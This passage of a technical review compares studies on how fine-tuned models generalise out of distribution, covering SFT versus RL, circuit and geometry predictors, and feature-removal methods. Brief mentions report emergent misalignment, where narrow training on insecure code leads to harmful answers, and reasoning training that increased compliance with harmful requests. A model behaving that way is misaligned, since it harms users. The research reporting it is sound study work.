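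The studies seem to disagree mostly because they have different aims. Li and colleagues compare many models and predict which rule each will follow. A by-product of learning the nesting rule helps with this prediction if it appears more often in models that learned the rule, even if it doesn't affect their answers. Huang and colleagues compare many prompts within one model. When the prompt changes, a by-product can easily stop predicting the answer, while a variable that the answer depends on is more likely to keep predicting it.

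The methods also need different information. Li and colleagues use only a model's behaviour on in-distribution strings, so they can make their prediction before the model processes an unfamiliar one. Huang and colleagues' method can flag a likely error without access to the correct answer, but only after the model has processed the unfamiliar prompt. It also requires a description of how the model solves the task, which the published tests took from earlier research.

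It is unclear how well either approach would work on less controlled problems. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested how edits to the prompt changed them. AI agents with tools for reading the model's activations predicted the effects of these edits no better than agents that read only the transcript.

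### From equal accuracy to a trade-off

The bracket and question-forming models all have nearly perfect ID accuracy, so they cannot show what a model gains on ID data by relying on a less robust feature. The researchers also knew the candidate rules beforehand. They defined hierarchical heads using the nesting rule, and a search for such heads would not have revealed the first-symbol heuristic. On a real frontier, the strategies may be unknown, and models may differ both in which rule they follow and in how well they learned the task.

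Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, avoid choosing a rule in advance. For each class, they extract a circuit, the small part of the network that produces the prediction, and compare the circuits for two kinds of image, such as photographs and drawings. If Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in the other, the score for c classes is

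CAS = (average of Sᵢᵢ) − (average of Sᵢⱼ over i ≠ j)

The score is high when a network uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in both domains but different circuits for dogs and horses. Across 48 image models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.58 for CKA. The models range from simple networks to a vision transformer, so they probably differ in ID accuracy too, and the correlation could partly reflect general ability. Calculating the score also requires some images unlike the main training data, because it compares circuits across domains. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of domains grows, but the proof assumes that models with higher OOD accuracy have higher scores.

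*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying a real trade-off. Chou and colleagues used 20 image architectures that each have an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights, with the newer set always having higher ID accuracy. They measured OOD performance by training a new linear classifier on each network's features for datasets with different classes, so they tested transfer to new tasks.

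Their predictors describe the cloud of points that the images of each class form in the last layer before the output. The number of random dimensions needed to keep P classes separable is

N = P · D / (Ψ (1 + R⁻²))

where D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R their effective radius and Ψ their utility, a number between 0 and 1. Flattening the clouds lowers D, which makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But lower D and lower Ψ both went with worse OOD performance. When the older weights had the higher D and Ψ, they also tended to transfer better, despite their lower ID accuracy.

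This fits the idea that a network can specialise too much in its training classes, losing variation within a class that would help with new ones. However, Chou and colleagues measured the shape of the clouds, not which features produce it. Two networks can have the same effective dimension but use different features, so finding out what the older weights had kept would still require probes or interventions on particular features.

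## What do comparisons of fine-tuned large language models show?

Most of the models discussed so far are classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. Large language models write out their answers, and developers usually fine-tune a pretrained one in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. For prompts x with given answers y*, SFT minimises the average of

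−log π(y* | x)

RL instead maximises the average reward r(x, y) over answers y that the model itself produces. The reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

There is only weak evidence of a trade-off in which supervised fine-tuning gives better in-distribution accuracy and reinforcement learning gives better out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers have also compared the accuracies of models trained with these two methods far more often than their features.

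### Does SFT memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. In its card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD version. In its navigation task, V-IRL, the model learns to follow a route using compass directions such as "north", and the OOD version requires relative directions such as "left". The prompt always states the current rule.

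They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows OOD results before and after this second stage.

| Task and change | Before | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game with images, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
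| Navigation with images, relative directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game with images, other card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so the fall from 16.7% to 11.1% is a difference of one route. The other declines under SFT are more convincing, especially in navigation with relative directions.

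These results don't establish a trade-off. In the card game with images, SFT was less accurate than RL under the training rule as well as out of distribution, and ten more SFT runs with other settings did not solve the problem. Chu and colleagues compared accuracies, not internal features.

They also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback. OOD accuracy still fell, so they concluded that SFT itself, not the data, caused the memorisation.

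### The same prompt every time

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure but explained it differently. If every training prompt gives the same rule, a model can ignore the rule and still fit the data. Adding mistakes to the examples doesn't change this.

The experiments testing this explanation used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the OOD prompts replaced these words with numbers, letters or random symbols. In a further test, the prompt specified numbers, but only the original words counted as correct. A high score on this test means the model solves the puzzle but ignores the new names.

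The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The L2 penalty is α‖θ − θ(base)‖², which keeps the weights θ close to those of the original model. The third column is the average success rate across the three sets of new names.

| Training | ID | New names | Original words despite new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompt | 92% | 0% | 83% |
| SFT, fixed prompt, α = 0.05 | 93% | 3% | 86% |
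| SFT, fixed prompt, α = 0.1 | 81% | 44% | 0% |
| SFT, fixed prompt, α = 0.5 | 77% | 59% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts with reasoning | 99% | 96% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 43% | 19% | 0% |

Among the models trained on a fixed prompt, the three with a penalty form a frontier. From the weakest penalty to the strongest, ID success falls by 16 points and success with new names rises by 56. The models also use different strategies, as the one with the weakest penalty keeps using the original words and the other two do not. Because this comparison is behavioural, it doesn't show whether the model with the weakest penalty has lost the ability to read the new names or still has it but doesn't use it.

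The penalty seems to lower ID success by limiting how much the model learns about the puzzle. Reading the moves' names from the prompt probably doesn't lower it. With the fixed prompt, "write 'up'" and "write the prompt's word for up" give the same answer on every training example, so the model could learn either strategy. When each training prompt gave the moves different names, the model learned to use them with almost no loss of ID success. Adding written reasoning produced a model that beats all the others on both measures.

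The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The penalised models trained for fewer epochs, and for the last three rows the researchers chose checkpoints partly by OOD results. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen model that had already been trained with RL on the task, so SFT matched or beat RL here partly by imitating an RL model. RL also did much better when it started from Qwen2.5-7B, with 90% ID success and 67% with new names.

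Varied prompts did not make the models better at harder puzzles. On larger grids with two boxes, Qwen's success rate fell from 19% to 9% with varied prompts alone, but rose to 40% when the examples also included reasoning.

### Longer training and more examples

Testing a model early in training can also make SFT look worse. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long written solutions. After one epoch, the model was much better at maths, but its results on other subjects had improved little or become worse. With further training, several of these results fell and then rose above the base model's.

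After eight epochs of training, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 95.1% on MATH500, a maths test, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems. Training on lower-quality solutions lowered accuracy to 74.8% in maths and 20.4% in programming. In both cases, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy changed in the same direction.

A trade-off appears when instruction following is the OOD measure. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning and kept only the final explanations, maths accuracy fell from 95.1% to 82.4%, but instruction-following accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.7%. The long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

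The amount of data matters too. RL usually generates several answers to each prompt, while SFT often uses one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (November 2026), Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on maths and twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. SFT with one correct answer per prompt reached similar maths scores but did worse on the other tasks.

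The researchers then enlarged the SFT dataset to include as many correct answers as RL had used (about 39,000), and SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number RL had used, made the two methods about equal. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the answers came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger one. As with Sokoban, RL had produced much of the data that made SFT successful. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes a related approach for vision-language models, filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

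Part of the original gap may reflect answer format. The SFT model trained on the larger model's answers scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. Lack of knowledge alone would not explain a score so far below chance, so the model probably often failed to give a scorable answer.

To find out what models learned from the extra examples, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in the training answers. It found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on new tasks. This is evidence about written strategies, but the labels don't show which internal features the models used.

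In their theory, SFT and RL differ only in how they weight cues. Each question has K cues, any of which can lead to a correct answer. The links from cues to answers are fixed in advance, so training changes only how much attention the model gives each cue. Both methods become accurate on ID prompts. On OOD prompts with only one cue, RL remains accurate because it has learned to use all K cues equally. SFT remains accurate if the answer for that cue made up at least 1/log K of its training answers for the question. If the share was at most 1/K, SFT is right at most half the time. The theory shows that different weights on shared features could explain the gap, but it assumes that the SFT and RL models share features.

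### Keeping old abilities is a different test

A model can do well on new versions of a task and still lose abilities it had before training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this loss in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or software tool use, with many settings for SFT and RL, and plotted accuracy on the new task against performance on unrelated benchmarks. RL raised accuracy on the new task with little loss on the other benchmarks, while SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities.

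The Pareto frontiers in these plots are between learning and retention, not between ID and OOD accuracy. A model could keep every earlier ability and still fail OOD, for example by writing "up" when a prompt tells it to write "1". In practice, the same kind of benchmark can be used to measure both retention and generalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues used the knowledge test MMLU for retention, while Hou and colleagues used its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for generalisation.

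The best predictor of forgetting was how much fine-tuning changed the model's answers on the new task, measured by the KL divergence

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ over answers y of π₀(y | x) log(π₀(y | x) / π(y | x))

averaged over prompts x, where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. In a small image experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of change in the activations explained only 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

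The image task shows why RL changes a model less. The network must answer with any even digit when the image shows an even digit, and with any odd digit when it shows an odd one. Suppose that for an image of an even digit, the network gives "4" a probability of 50%, "8" a probability of 10%, and odd digits 40%. RL can remove the odd answers and keep "4" five times as likely as "8". SFT on examples labelled "8" would train the network to stop answering "4", although that answer was already correct.

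How much a model forgets depends more on the answers it is trained on than on the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions, the network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a larger change in answers damages earlier abilities. The distance between two sets of activations also doesn't show which features changed.

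### Comparing the internal features

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared features between models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems with SFT or RL. They then trained crosscoders on the base and fine-tuned models. Crosscoders use one dictionary of features to describe the activations of several models.

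Most features were about equally strong before and after fine-tuning. The SFT models had many more features nearly exclusive to them than the RL models did, and had lost more of the base model's features. RL mostly kept the existing features and changed their strength. This resembles the second answer from the first section, shared features with different weights, but the comparison is between each fine-tuned model and its base.

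The RL models scored higher than the SFT models on all three maths tests and all five other tests, so this comparison is not between models that trade in-distribution accuracy for out-of-distribution accuracy. For Qwen3-4B, RL reached 77.0% on MATH500, compared with 68.4% for SFT, and 89.5% on a science test, compared with 51.8%.

The two runs also differed in ways other than the training method. SFT used a learning rate fifty times as high and imitated solutions written by another model, and either difference could produce more new features. Both runs lasted one epoch, which Ren and colleagues found can be too short for an SFT model to recover its performance on other subjects.

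Shi and colleagues then looked for features that cause RL's better generalisation. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly, and found features that were more active in the RL model across all five non-maths tests. There were 50 such features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the base models corrected their answers to 12% to 56% of these questions.

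These effects are hard to interpret because the questions were chosen so that the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can only lower the RL model's accuracy and raise the base model's. On a question with four options, a base model that randomly switched to another answer would be right a third of the time. On PIQA, another test, which has two options per question, any switch would be right. Shi and colleagues did not ablate random features for comparison or report the effect on all questions. The experiment shows that the features can influence answers, but not that they are responsible for the RL models' higher OOD accuracy.

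### Removing unwanted features

A more direct causal test is to remove a feature that seems spurious and measure OOD accuracy. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced such a method, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use either profession or gender.

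SHIFT then has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to describe the model's activations as separate features.
2. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers on the training data.
3. Ask a person to identify those that are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero, and optionally retrain the final classifier on the original data.

Of the 67 most influential features, 55 appeared to concern gender. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy for profession from 62% to 89% on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Retraining the final classifier raised it to 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues did not need labelled examples in which gender and profession conflicted, but their method does require a person to recognise which features are irrelevant. This was easy for gender but may be hard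 for subtler cues.

SHIFT probably moved the classifier along a frontier. Before the deletion, its answers on the balanced set matched profession 62% of the time and gender 87% of the time. Let a be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and b its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Then

(a + b)/2 = 0.62

(a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.87

which gives a = 0.99 and b = 0.25. The original classifier's ID accuracy was therefore about 99%. If the final classifier is about equally accurate for all four groups, its ID accuracy is 93%. It would have lost about 6 points on the groups that match the training data and gained 68 on the others. The model already had the features it needed for profession, and deleting the gender features made the classifier rely on them.

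Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted features during training. It starts with directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concepts. If v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1, the method replaces each activation vector h with

h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

This removes everything that h contains along those directions, so the model has to fit the training data without them. One test was on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced such answers about tenfold without lowering performance on the training task, so the result shows no trade-off between ID and OOD performance. The OOD measure here is the rate of harmful answers, not accuracy.

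Neither method shows that removing features will always help. SAE-FT, which restricts changes to CLIP's features, made CLIP barely more robust than a simpler penalty did.

### Which of two features will a model follow?

In the SHIFT experiments, the biography classifier mostly followed gender. Recent experiments on "feature strength" tried to predict such outcomes for 37 properties of text. In one case, the training data contained only Spanish code and English prose, so a classifier could use either the language or the presence of code. When Qwen3-1.7B was fine-tuned on these data and tested on Spanish prose and English code, it followed the language.

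They repeated this for 1,326 combinations and gave each feature a strength s, much like a chess rating. If D(A, B) is the average log-odds with which the classifier follows feature A over feature B on the conflicting examples, then

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

For example, a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. This formula predicted the winner in 92.4% of fine-tuning contests, using strengths estimated from all the other pairs. The language of a passage was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest.

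The researchers also trained probes on the original model's activations. The features that won with probes often differed from those that won with fine-tuning, and feature strengths under the two methods were only weakly correlated. For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how much it changed the average activations. This relation was weaker for fine-tuning, so a feature that is prominent in a pretrained model is not necessarily the one the model will rely on after fine-tuning.

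Which feature the fine-tuned model learned depended on the prompt as well as the data. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the model towards it. Reversing how the features were paired in the data could also change which one it learned. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, the model learned mood, but when confident passages were sad and hedged ones were happy, it learned confidence. AI tools ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

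In these experiments, both features predict every training label, so neither gives higher ID accuracy. When models trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, the spurious feature may be more reliable than the core one on ID data. Nobody has yet shown that feature strengths predict how a model will weight the two features in that case.
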